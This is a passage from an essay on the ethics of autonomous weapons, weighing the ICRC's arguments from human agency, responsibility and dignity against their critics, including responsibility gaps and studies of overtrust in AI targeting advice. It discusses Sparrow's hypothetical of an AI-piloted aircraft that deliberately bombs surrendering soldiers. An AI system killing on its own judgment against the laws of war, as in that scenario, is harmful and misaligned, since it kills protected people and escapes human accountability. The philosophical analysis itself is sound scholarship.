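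A delay between the decision to fire a cruise missile and the strike does not remove human agency, because someone has chosen the target. But the delay can make the result harder to foresee, since a bus may stop beside the target while the missile is in the air. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon for two minutes over empty desert may have a better idea of the consequences than one who fired a missile at a city building an hour ago.

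Choosing a particular target is different from foreseeing the result of an attack, and the ICRC appeals to both. It describes predictability as a way to connect human agency with the outcome. But it also says that a weapon that attacked combatants very predictably could still raise concerns about agency. Those concerns make sense only if it matters in itself that a person chose the particular target.

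Artillery is a harder case for the ICRC. In a barrage, gunners aim to fill an area with fire, not to hit a given target. Heller adds other practices, such as firing at a suspected enemy position to make the enemy move or shoot back. He also cites the Mark 46 torpedo, which is fired from a helicopter after a sonar contact and seeks out any submarine within range. Another of his examples, the CAPTOR mine of the Cold War, lay in deep water and launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. According to Heller, the ICRC's demand for intent would rule out all of these, although armed forces have long used them without ethical objection.

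The naval examples are the weaker part of his case. CAPTOR fits the ICRC's definition of an AWS, so it shows only that people have tolerated at least one such weapon, in a place with hardly any civilians. The helicopter crew intends to attack the particular submarine on the sonar, even if the torpedo might find another.

The barrage is harder to explain away. The ICRC could answer that gunners choose the place and the moment, so the attack reflects their intent even though they do not know whom they will kill. But an AWS could be active over the same 400-metre square for the same five minutes as a barrage, and strike only armoured vehicles. Its user would know roughly as much as the gunners about where and when the strikes will happen, and more about what they will hit. If the gunners have decided on their attack, it is hard to deny that the user of the AWS has too. One could conclude that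 barrages are also wrong, but the ICRC does not say so.

Missile defences pose a different difficulty because some must fire before a person could react. The ICRC accepts that a human supervisor may only be able to switch one off after a bad shot, to prevent the next one. If a commander must decide on each attack, these systems fall far short, but the ICRC does not reject them. It says that whether the risk is acceptable may depend on the weapon's reliability, the surroundings, the task and the target. The ICRC does not find protecting soldiers a convincing argument for autonomy in targeting, since remote-controlled weapons can usually protect them as well, but it allows that missile defence may be an exception.

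Part of the explanation may be that the commander often has a definite group of targets in mind. On many ship-defence guns, an operator normally picks the targets and turns on the automatic mode when too many missiles arrive at once. That does not explain the case of a gun that someone leaves in automatic mode all night. A better explanation is that requiring a human to decide is plausible for killing and injuring people, but much less so for destroying a rocket in flight. The ICRC applies the requirement to destroying objects as well because people may be in or near them, and it cites friendly-fire incidents involving the American Patriot air-defence system. This is a good reason for caution when people may be present, and it suggests that the argument is really about human lives.

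Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have had trouble explaining why it should matter morally whether an AWS or a human combatant kills someone. This may be because ordinary weapons often kill people whom nobody picked out, while some uses of AWS leave very little to chance.

### Whether activating the weapon is the decision

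The main objection to the agency argument is that the person who activates the weapon does decide on the attack. Heller writes that when an AWS uses lethal force, "a human has decided to kill", and that this human is whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would target. He notes that even Robert Sparrow, a prominent opponent of AWS, accepts that one could see a robot as a tool that one person uses to try to kill another, even if the victim's identity is not yet settled.

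In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) distinguishes between the "macro-choice" of the person who programs an AWS to kill enemy combatants and the machine's later "micro-choice" of one combatant over another. He does not think the micro-choice wrongs the combatant selected. When a mortar crew fires at enemy positions, nobody may ever know why one soldier died and another lived, except that one was in the wrong place.

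Ordinary ideas about intention also support the objection. Someone who poisons a well intends to kill whoever drinks from it. We would ordinarily say that the poisoner, not the well, decided to kill, even if the poisoner did not know the victims' names.

The ICRC argues that a person's reasons for activating an autonomous weapon in the specific circumstances must be directly connected to the consequences of the resulting attack. It considers it "not enough" to say that humans developed, deployed and activated the weapon.

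The ICRC hardly argues for this reply, but it has some merit. Some mines have killed people long after the war in which soldiers laid them. The soldiers decided to lay the mines, but it would be odd to say that they decided to attack a farmer's child born after they went home. In such a case, at least, deciding to put a weapon in place is not deciding on the attack. Similarly, if a law imposes death automatically for a certain crime and no judge may consider the defendant, the legislators have decided on the rule, but nobody has decided that this defendant should die. The comparison has limits, since soldiers in battle do not weigh each enemy's case as a judge should weigh a defendant's. But it does show that a decision about a class of people can differ from a decision about one of them.

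Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, raise a similar point against Heller. They accept that humans will always play some part in using AWS, but expect human roles and agency to change. They ask whether programming a system whose specific effects nobody can know exactly is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that they never explain how a human decision in each case would keep war from becoming more barbaric. If AWS would one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, he sees no moral reason to refuse them.

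If autonomous weapon systems (AWS) would reduce the risk to civilians, that is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks human decisions make war less bloody. It does not refute the view that a human decision matters in itself, but anyone who holds that view still has to say how many extra deaths a human decision would be worth. The ICRC partly avoids this question by doubting that AWS would reduce the risk. It regards such claims as contentious without supporting evidence, and says they depend heavily on context.

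Even if activating a weapon is sometimes not enough to make the attack a human decision, the ICRC does not say when. In its November 2017 statement to the CCW, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, it said that "a point may be reached" where humans are so far removed in time and space that machines have in effect taken over the decision. In the 2018 report it acknowledged that questions remain about how close the connection must be and what form it must take. Some people in the debate doubted that anyone could find a clear point, and proposed that states first agree on a general principle of minimum human control and then work out how humans should take part in the decision.

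The ICRC's description of ethically adequate control doesn't provide a threshold either. The ICRC defines such control as the type and degree that preserves human agency and upholds moral responsibility, which it says requires a sufficiently close connection between intent and outcome. This definition doesn't specify how close the connection must be, so it can't be used to determine whether 20 square kilometres and three hours is too much for the officer to have adequate control.

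The distinction can be real even without a precise threshold. There is no particular day on which a child becomes an adult, but states still set an age of majority, and some ages would plainly be wrong. Similarly, the agency argument gives states a reason to limit how long and how widely an AWS may operate, and a basis for judging one use worse than another. It does not establish what the exact limits should be, or that every AWS falls on the wrong side of the distinction.

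### The freedom not to fire

Leveringhaus (2016), in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, makes a different argument about agency, one that does not depend on how precisely the user's intent picks out a target. He accepts much of the activation objection and describes these weapons as executing targeting decisions that their human programmers have made. He objects that they replace human agency with artificial agency when the decision is carried out. A soldier with an enemy in their sights can still decline to shoot, whereas an AWS fires once it has found a match.

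Davison used this argument in the 2018 report, citing an earlier book by Leveringhaus. An autonomous weapon system that could reliably recognise enemy combatants would attack whenever someone matched its target signature. A person controlling a weapon in the same situation could decide not to attack for wider ethical reasons, even if the combatant was a lawful target.

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) illustrates the point with a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A man ran along the top of an enemy trench in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot, but said he held his fire partly because a man holding up his trousers was visibly a "fellow-creature" and not a "Fascist".

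Shany and Shereshevsky point out that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but do not oblige them to, so soldiers can always hold back. They fear that AWS would replace this selective use of force with attacks on every lawful target, all the time. This seems exaggerated, because a commander can leave the weapon switched off or give it a target profile much narrower than the law allows. But the commander makes those choices before anyone has seen the target, and so can't make exceptions for things no commander would think of in advance, such as a man holding up his trousers.

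This argument also gives a clearer test than the ICRC's demand for a close connection, which is whether a person can still call off the attack on this particular target. A soldier with a rifle can, but someone who has laid a mine and left cannot. An operator who supervises an AWS and can override it passes in principle, although Leveringhaus admits that the real chance of intervening may be vanishingly small. The high-altitude bomber pilot is an awkward case, because the pilot can refuse to release the bomb but never sees the people below. Leveringhaus accepts that, on his argument, many established weapons are more troubling than people usually think.

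### Whether that freedom does more good than harm

Heller's main criticism is that the same freedom allows soldiers to do terrible things. A soldier who can disobey an order to kill civilians can also obey it, and Heller thinks obedience is far more common. He cites a count of 20 conflict locations where armed groups or forces were each deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Mercy also cannot prevent mistakes, and he quotes an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. He proposes that engineers could program an autonomous weapon system never to attack anyone it identified as a civilian, and make it impossible for its commander to override that rule.

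The figures on massacres support Heller's argument less than he suggests. Armies and militias that murder civilians on a large scale often do so because their leaders want it. Such leaders would not buy a weapon programmed not to attack civilians, or would have someone remove the restriction. Heller's safeguard would work best in armies that already try to obey the law. Its main benefit there, still a real one, would be to stop individual soldiers who kill out of anger or fear.

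Heller also doubts that sparing enemy soldiers is always good. At Anzio in the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the German's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Nobody knows what the German did afterwards, and Heller points out that he may have gone on to kill prisoners. Such mercy also seems to be the exception. Heller cites figures from Vietnam suggesting that about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy. That figure does not show how many of the others held back out of pity, and some who fired may have missed on purpose.

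Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid the dispute over good and bad emotions by basing their argument on choice itself. They think it matters to both the soldier and the target that the outcome is not fixed in advance, even if the soldier holds back on a whim. Their argument therefore depends less on soldiers being kind, but it is also less attractive. The chance of being spared matters to the target, but it is less clear why the chance of an arbitrary reprieve should justify using a weapon that kills more people overall.

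Engineers could perhaps build restraint into the weapon. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, expects that complex AWS will be able to decline commands, for example when there are many civilians near the target. That would answer the common complaint that machines cannot refuse an illegal order. But he thinks it would create another problem for agency, because a user whose weapon stops them from breaking the law has not chosen to obey it, even if the consequences may look the same. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon built to hold back where the law allows force would weaken part of their case. They also note that such restraint would follow a program. Orwell was not following a rule when he chose not to shoot a half-dressed man, though an engineer could write such a rule for a weapon.

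Leveringhaus considers the freedom not to fire morally desirable but not decisive. In his view, combatants have no moral claim not to be killed by their enemies, so a weapon that cannot show mercy does not violate their rights. Saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of that freedom, but he puts the burden of proof on those who want to use AWS. Zając (2020), in *Bez prawa do litości*, a review of arguments from dignity, similarly concludes that the argument from the absence of mercy is valid but not enough to justify a global ban.

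## Moral responsibility: who can answer for the attack

In its 2018 report, the ICRC asks for a person who can give a reason for attacking a particular target. A law can settle who must pay compensation or stand trial after an attack, but it cannot supply that person. The ICRC fears that AWS make such reasons harder to give, even when everyone knows who is liable.

### Liability and reasons

A state could make whoever activates an autonomous weapon liable for everything the weapon does, and make programmers and manufacturers liable for malfunctions. The ICRC accepts that this deals with legal responsibility "to some extent", and presumes that armed forces already treat their existing autonomous systems this way. In a footnote, it raises a doubt about criminal liability, because guilt usually depends on what the accused knew and intended, and someone who activated a weapon without knowing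 how it would behave may lack both knowledge and intent. Prosecutors may also lack evidence.

Better laws could remove some of these doubts, but they would not provide a reason for the attack. Some countries make a dog's owner pay for any bite, however careful the owner was. An injured postman then knows whom to sue, but the owner can't give him a reason for the bite, because the owner never had one.

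The ICRC's argument about moral responsibility depends on the difference between explaining a strike and justifying it. After a strike, investigators may find that the weapon fired because its targets matched the target signature. This explains what caused the strike, just as a broken bolt might explain why a bridge fell. To justify the strike, someone would have to say why it was right to attack these people in these circumstances. According to the ICRC, giving reasons helps establish moral responsibility and makes people feel that others treat them justly. Someone who activated an autonomous weapon without considering the particular target can offer only a general reason, so the ICRC concludes that moral responsibility is weaker.

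Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, distinguishes causes from reasons in much the same way. An eyewitness can report what happened, but someone answerable for an act has to explain what good they saw in it. By this standard, even perfect records kept by an AWS could only show what happened. More transparent software would help users understand what they were about to authorise, which might improve their reasons, but they would still have to supply those reasons themselves.

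One could object that soldiers' reasons are often just as general. The only reason a rifleman can give for shooting an enemy sentry may be that the man was an enemy soldier, which would apply equally to the next sentry. The ICRC does not discuss this objection. A possible answer is that the rifleman could have noticed if the general reason did not apply, for instance because the sentry had dropped his weapon and raised his hands, while the user of an AWS might not be able to notice this.

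An officer can more easily answer in advance for an autonomous weapon's attacks when its targets are alike. One who switches on a ship's missile defences can say beforehand that anything approaching on a certain course and at a certain speed would probably have killed members of the crew, and this reason covers almost every shot the system will fire. People differ more than missiles do and change faster, so a reason given beforehand is less likely to cover every attack on them. The ICRC also holds that, even against a lawful target, the law allows only the force necessary for a legitimate military purpose. If so, a match with a target signature does not show that it was necessary to kill someone whom soldiers could easily have captured.

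The claim about feeling justly treated is weaker. The ICRC gives no evidence for it, and armies seldom explain themselves to the families of the enemy soldiers they kill. It is more plausible when civilians are killed, because their relatives often demand an explanation.

### Sparrow's three candidates

Robert Sparrow made a stronger claim ten years before the ICRC's round table. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it may have wanted to frighten the soldiers' comrades. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considered who should face it here, and rejected each candidate:

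- The programmer is to blame only if negligent. If the makers warned buyers that the system might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commander accepted a risk by sending the machine into battle, as one does when ordering artillery fire. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the commander for them.
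- The machine cannot be responsible unless people could punish it, and punishment requires that it can suffer in a way that moves us as human suffering does. A machine that met this condition would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then no longer spare our own side's lives, which was the point of building it.

Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, whose commanders do not control their choices but who are too young to be fully responsible for them. He also held that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise we treat the enemy like vermin, and courts have nobody to convict of war crimes. Since no candidate is suitable, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical. Philosophers call the problem a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by learning machines.

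Sparrow's main argument depends on what it means for a machine to choose. He admitted that if it means only that nobody can fully predict the machine, the comparison with artillery may hold and the commander stays responsible. He needed a stronger sense, in which the machine could really have done otherwise, and he conceded that the nature of this "could" remained somewhat mysterious. He also accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. His main argument therefore doesn't cover many of the weapons within the ICRC's definition.

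His passing remark about anti-personnel mines is more useful to the ICRC. He suggested that mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed. This objection applies however simple the weapon is.

### What commanders can answer for

Several philosophers think Sparrow was too quick to excuse the commander. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, summarise Johannes Himmelreich's reply that a commander may have no control over a particular harm but does control the risk of it. Suppose tests show that a weapon hits the wrong person once in every 500 strikes. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes should expect about two such errors, without knowing which strikes will go wrong. The commander can still choose how many strikes to order and where, and can answer for those choices.

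*The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies similar reasoning to Sparrow's commander, who was free not to activate the weapon and could foresee that an autonomous system might make mistakes. The argument is weak if it means that foreseeing some error is enough for blame, because all drivers know that accidents happen, and we don't blame careful drivers for all of theirs. It works better as an argument about recklessness. Sending a weapon into a populated area is already seriously wrong if nobody can say what it will do. On this view, the commander is more to blame when the weapon is less predictable, whereas Sparrow thought the commander was less responsible.

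If, on the other hand, the weapon was well tested, the risk was low and the commander took care, a wrongful death might be nobody's fault, but this also happens with ordinary weapons. Sparrow allowed for such accidents and objected only to weapons for which it would *typically* be impossible to hold anyone responsible. Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases some person will obviously be responsible for deciding to deploy an autonomous weapon and for what follows.

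A junior officer is a harder case, because someone whose superiors issue a weapon, vouch for it and order its use may not be reckless in obeying. The blame would then move up to those who bought and approved the weapon, and investigators might have trouble dividing it among them.

States could avoid that difficulty by naming a responsible person in advance. Kiener's earlier paper *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could take responsibility for harm done by AI simply by declaring that they do. Accepting responsibility in advance would partly answer Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since an officer who knows the terms of a post when accepting it has less reason to complain than one who learns them at a court martial. The usual objection is that nobody can create moral responsibility merely by declaring it.

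States can also be slow to set such terms. According to a 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australian military doctrine had not yet settled what standard to hold soldiers to when AI makes a targeting recommendation. Even a perfect system for assigning responsibility would not resolve the ICRC's concern, because an officer who agreed in advance to answer for every strike may still be unable to explain why a particular one was right.

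### Too many people to blame

Kiener's 2025 paper argues that harm caused by AI creates the opposite of a gap, because too many people are responsible for it. The argument starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. The child's parents are entitled to ask him to account for it, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he took every care and it was not enough.

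Kiener concludes that people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. They need not have done anything wrong. For a self-driving car, these people include engineers, testers, regulators, safety consultants and users. For an AWS, they would presumably also include commanders and procurement officials. In practice, however, nobody can demand answers from all of them, and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

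The ICRC's 2018 report warns of a "diffusion" of responsibility, as if each person had less of it when more people were involved. Kiener rejects this idea. If two assassins shoot the same victim, each is responsible for the whole death. In his view, a person is either answerable or not, although the duty to answer may be stronger for some people than for others.

But the ICRC wants someone who can say why a strike was right, and the lorry driver's answer is not a justification. He killed the child by accident, so nobody expects him to have had a reason. A strike by an AWS on an enemy soldier is normally no accident, because the weapon has done what its user activated it to do. Kiener's account ensures that somebody must answer for the strike, but not that they can justify it.

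Other recent work, by Oimann and Tollon, suggests that the dispute is partly about the concept of responsibility. They divide philosophers into those who think that people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, and those who think that our practices of holding each other responsible come first. Sparrow and Himmelreich both belong to the first camp, though Himmelreich denies that there is a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody in the second camp who believed in a gap, presumably because practices can adapt to new machines. If they are right, learning more about a weapon will not by itself settle whether it creates a gap. But they also complain that philosophers have discussed autonomous weapons too generally, without looking at what specific systems can do.

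Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed responsibility gap is one of two older problems. Either many people each contributed a little, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, or we have to accept that groups can be responsible as groups. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) still describes an open debate between "fatalists", who think nobody can close the gap, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can handle it.

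*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on human teams that work with swarms of machines, distinguishes a "culpability gap", where nobody can legitimately be blamed, from a "moral accountability gap", where people can't explain to others why a decision was made. Sparrow's argument is about culpability, while the ICRC's is mostly about whether people can explain the decision, so evidence that there is always someone to blame does not refute the ICRC's argument.

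### The moral buffer

People can also stop feeling responsible for decisions that are still theirs. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) called this effect of computer interfaces a "moral buffer". Operators come to see the computer as a legitimate authority and treat it as morally responsible for the decision. One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a system that hospitals used to predict when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only as an aid, but if it is usually right, overworked doctors may start to follow it routinely and feel that the computer made the decision to turn off life support.

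Cummings proposed the moral buffer as a hypothesis and supported it with other people's experiments. In one, 39 of 40 people followed an automated system's incorrect advice at least once, although they could have checked it against other information. In another, 29 male computer science students discussed who was to blame for computer errors, and the results suggested that they held the computer at least partly responsible. Cummings also cited Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks to someone they could see, but only 35% refused when the person was out of sight. That shows the effect of distance, which a rifle scope or a bomber also creates. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the American defence institute DKI APCSS, argues similarly that AI in general speeds up a long trend towards killing from further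 away, without changing the moral structure of war.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two more recent experiments, which came closer to a military situation by simulating drone warfare. In each of 12 trials, participants judged whether an ambiguous image showed enemies or civilians. An AI agent then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants did not know that the agent's advice was random, and they trusted it more than they should have.

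The 2025 field study *Robots in the moral loop* cites laboratory findings that people can obey robots in a position of authority about as much as they obey humans in one, and that they sometimes trust moral advice from AI as much as advice from a person. It notes that most such studies involved short encounters and dilemmas with only two options.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that people defer to machines. They are less direct evidence of a moral buffer, because someone can follow bad advice and still feel terrible about the result. They also concern machines that advise, whereas an AWS needs no approval for each strike. They are most relevant to the person who supervises an AWS and could stop it. Cummings describes operators of the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft,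 killing three people.

Outsiders may misplace blame too. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested Sparrow's bombing scenario on 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. (Kneer had also attended the ICRC's round table.) Each participant read one of two versions, in which either a human pilot or an AI pilot bombed the surrendering soldiers. Participants rated the bombing about equally wrong in both versions on a seven-point scale, with no statistically significant difference. So the use of a machine did not make the act seem more excusable, and people who see a wrong usually want someone to answer for it.

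Kneer and Christen warn that people may direct this desire at a blameless officer, or at the machine, which would benefit a manufacturer with something to hide. In some earlier experiments, participants judged machines less harshly than humans, and in others at least as harshly.

None of this shows that responsibility passes to the machine, and an operator who feels that the computer decided is mistaken. But people who do not expect to answer for a decision may take less care over it, so legal liability may do more moral good than the ICRC suggests. In a flight simulator study that Cummings cites, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors from over-relying on automation and performed better overall. A clear rule that supervisors must explain each strike could have a similar effect, provided they have time to intervene.

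### Gap or dilution

The ICRC uses the phrase "responsibility gap" once in the 2018 report, in a list of others' arguments. Elsewhere it writes that responsibility may suffer "erosion" or "diffusion", or that removing human intent from a specific attack "weakens" it. The difference is partly one of wording. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much we intuitively think there should be, so even a partial shortfall would count. But the ICRC's case does not require a gap in Sparrow's sense, in which nobody at all is responsible.

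The ICRC's case is stronger without Sparrow's responsibility gap. To defend the gap, the ICRC would have to show that machines choose in a sense that frees their commanders from blame, which is hard to reconcile with its own view that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. It can instead make the weaker claim that a commander who is fully to blame for taking a reckless risk may still have no good answer for why a particular person had to die. That claim is compatible with everything Himmelreich and Wood say.

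"Erosion" describes the problem better than "diffusion", the ICRC's other word for it. Wars have always involved many people, and if Kiener is right, adding more does not reduce anyone's share of the responsibility. "Erosion" fits because the reason the responsible person can give for the attack gets worse as the user knows less about the target and its circumstances.

The claim that AWS weaken responsibility supports a weaker conclusion than the claim that they remove it. If nobody could be responsible for what an AWS did, Sparrow's principle would forbid its use outright, however many lives it saved. But if responsibility is only weakened, a defender of AWS could weigh that loss against other considerations and accept it in exchange for fewer civilian deaths. The ICRC could reply that this exchange is much easier to accept when the targets are missiles, because one general reason covers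 nearly every strike, than when they are people, because the user may have no reason that fits the particular person the weapon finds.

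## Human dignity: why the manner of killing matters

Even if someone could be held fully accountable for a strike, a soldier who died in it might still have been wronged, because nobody considered his life before ending it. The ICRC treats this as a question of human dignity. The 2018 report's central claim about dignity is that it matters how people die in war and how others decide to kill them, as well as whether they die.

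### A complaint open to lawful targets

The argument depends on the agency premise. If the user of an AWS has not decided on a particular attack, the weapon fires because a sensor reading matched a target profile, and nobody has considered the person it detected. Killing people this way treats them as objects, which wrongs them even if the law allows the enemy to kill them. The objection applies even to a weapon that hits only enemy combatants and kills them instantly. But if activating the weapon counts as deciding on each attack, as Heller maintains, the agency premise is false and the argument fails.

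The ICRC's concern about dignity is first for the combatants whom an AWS targets, and the ICRC considers it particularly relevant to how combatants treat each other. Its concern is second for civilians whom an attack on a lawful target may endanger. The argument is harder to defend for civilians. When a pilot bombs a bridge and kills a family driving across it, nobody decided to kill that particular family either. At most, someone estimated beforehand how many civilians might die and judged the number acceptable. If dignity requires an attacker to consider each civilian as an individual, ordinary collateral damage already violates it.

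In this part of the report, Davison almost always qualifies the claim that AWS undermine dignity with a phrase such as "it is argued", "for some" or "according to this argument". In its own voice, the ICRC calls dignity a "core ethical consideration" and describes its loss as a universal concern. That commits the organisation to taking the objection seriously, but hardly to accepting it. Dignity is also missing from the ICRC's definition of ethically adequate control, which mentions only agency and moral responsibility. In his summary for the ICRC blog, Davison lists the loss of dignity as a "related" concern and refers readers to the full report for an explanation.

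### Death by algorithm

The report's main source for the argument is Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In 2013 he warned the UN Human Rights Council that letting robots kill people might "denigrate the value of life itself". The ICRC quotes a later talk at a CCW meeting, in which he said that people targeted by such machines "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons" that would release force without being able to consider whether there was another way out.

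Heyns (2017) called this a new case, "death by algorithm", a phrase the ICRC took up in 2021. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) summarises his reasoning. Heyns relied on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which closely links the right to life with the right to dignity. He argued that AWS would violate both rights even if they followed the laws of war as well as soldiers do. Without human deliberation, he reasoned, the choice of whom to kill would be arbitrary, and the victims would have no chance to appeal to their enemy's humanity. He added that the people in whose name the weapons killed would also lose dignity, because they would have given up the chance to make a moral decision.

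Asking whether there is "no other way out" makes most sense in policing. A police officer may normally kill only to protect life, and only when nothing less will do, but a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep. So a suspect has a strong claim that someone should consider his particular case before shooting him, and an enemy combatant has a much weaker one. The ICRC's limit of necessary force narrows the difference, but it still allows soldiers to kill people who pose no immediate threat. The argument from dignity is therefore more convincing against a police robot than against an autonomous weapon in battle.

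Campaigners have since put the argument in terms of data. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) defines "digital dehumanisation" as reducing people to data that is then used to make decisions that harm them. This version also raises a practical problem, because someone has to write the target profile, and it may fit some people badly. The briefing cites a UN expert's worry that a weapon might not be able to tell whether a disabled person's assistive device is a threat. However, the definition is too broad to explain what is wrong with AWS in particular. A drone operator may see only a pale shape on a thermal image, which is also data. The difference must be that the operator judges the shape to be a person before firing, so the objection is again about the missing human decision.

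### Shells, mines and bombs

Gunners, minelayers and bomber crews often know as little about the people they kill as the user of an AWS does, and death by their weapons seems no more dignified than death by an accurate AWS. Sharkey reports that one critic, Saxton, argues that war compromises dignity in general, because armies sacrifice people for military objectives, and that a weapon's autonomy alone does not violate dignity. Sharkey, who supports a ban, concludes that AWS offend against dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too.

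A week after the 2018 report came out, Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, raised the same objection on the ICRC's blog. She considered two accounts of dignity. On the first, from Kant, dignity is a worth beyond any price, and people have it because they are autonomous. An AWS that kills people ends their ability to make choices, but so does a rifle. On the second, from Jeremy Waldron, dignity is a high rank that nobles once enjoyed and everyone now shares. It might then be degrading to be killed by something of lower rank, such as a machine. But then a virus would also violate the dignity of the people it killed, which Pop finds counter-intuitive, and someone would have to show why an intelligent machine must rank below us. She advised people to stop using the word "dignity" in this debate until they agree on what it means.

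Pop dismisses the Kantian account too quickly. She explains that by autonomy Kant meant the capacity to govern oneself by moral principles, not simply the freedom to make one's own choices, but she uses the second meaning when she tests the argument against AWS. Kantians object to how one person treats another, and that can differ between two killings that do the same damage to the victims. A soldier who shoots an enemy to take a trench and one who shoots an enemy to win a bet both kill a lawful target, but the second treats a man's life as a plaything. A similar reply can defend the account based on rank against the example of the virus. A virus has no attitude to anyone, but a person who released one would, and in the same way any insult in being killed by a machine would come from whoever sent the machine.

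The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has been the main critic of the dignity argument. In Sharkey's summary, he complains that people apply the word "dignity" to the human species as a whole, stretch it to cover all of morality, or use it merely to express horror. He reserves it for a short list of individual rights, including the right not to suffer severe humiliation and the right not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends. He doubts that AWS violate the dignity of combatants, who know what war involves and may have been able to stay out of it. He thinks civilians have a stronger claim because they usually cannot escape. But the violation would come from their intense dread of weapons that only one side has, that nobody can predict and that may not distinguish them from fighters. Other weapons, such as remote-controlled drones, can cause similar dread.

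This reverses the ICRC's order, in which combatants come first. Birnbacher's reason for setting combatants aside is weak. Conscripts often cannot stay out of a war, and a volunteer who knows the enemy has poison gas still has a complaint if the enemy uses it on him. Birnbacher's point about dread is better, but it concerns the weapons' effects on people who live near them, and better-behaved machines or tighter limits on their use could reduce that dread.

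The worry about one-sided use persists. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, a guest post for the ICRC's blog, Owuamanam (2026) warned that automated force will fall hardest on those least able to build or resist it. That may well be true, and it would be unjust, but people without air defences already face this imbalance with other countries' bombers.

### Respect for an enemy

In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow tries to explain how a weapon could be disrespectful even if it killed only legitimate targets. He starts from Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre", in which Nagel argues that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, must be aimed at them as subjects and show an attitude to them, not just to the situation. Shooting at soldiers because they are fighting meets this standard, but starving their families to make them surrender does not. Sparrow calls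 what Nagel requires an interpersonal relationship. At first sight, this relationship is missing when an AWS launches an attack, because in a sense nobody has decided whether the target should live or die.

Sparrow saw the difficulty himself. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship of respect could hold between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. People who fire cruise missiles or lay mines usually do not know whom they will kill either, so if such a relationship is possible with these weapons, it should also be possible with autonomous weapons. Sparrow added that the comparison might also make people more uncomfortable with missiles and mines.

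Sparrow's solution was to treat respect as partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, although the dead feel nothing, because it expresses contempt for their humanity. Ideas about what counts as mutilation change over time, but the belief that soldiers owe respect to the enemy's dead is much more stable. Sparrow argued that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill expresses a profound disrespect for human life. An officer who sends one therefore has a relationship with the victims, but a disrespectful one.

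This version of the argument does not depend on the agency premise. The officer could have decided on every attack and still have chosen an insulting way to carry it out. But the argument relies heavily on public attitudes. In the Ipsos polls, opposition to AWS varied widely between countries, and not all opponents were worried about dignity. Agreement that mutilating corpses is disrespectful is surely much wider. If people got used to AWS, as they have to missiles, Sparrow's argument would imply that the same killings were no longer disrespectful.

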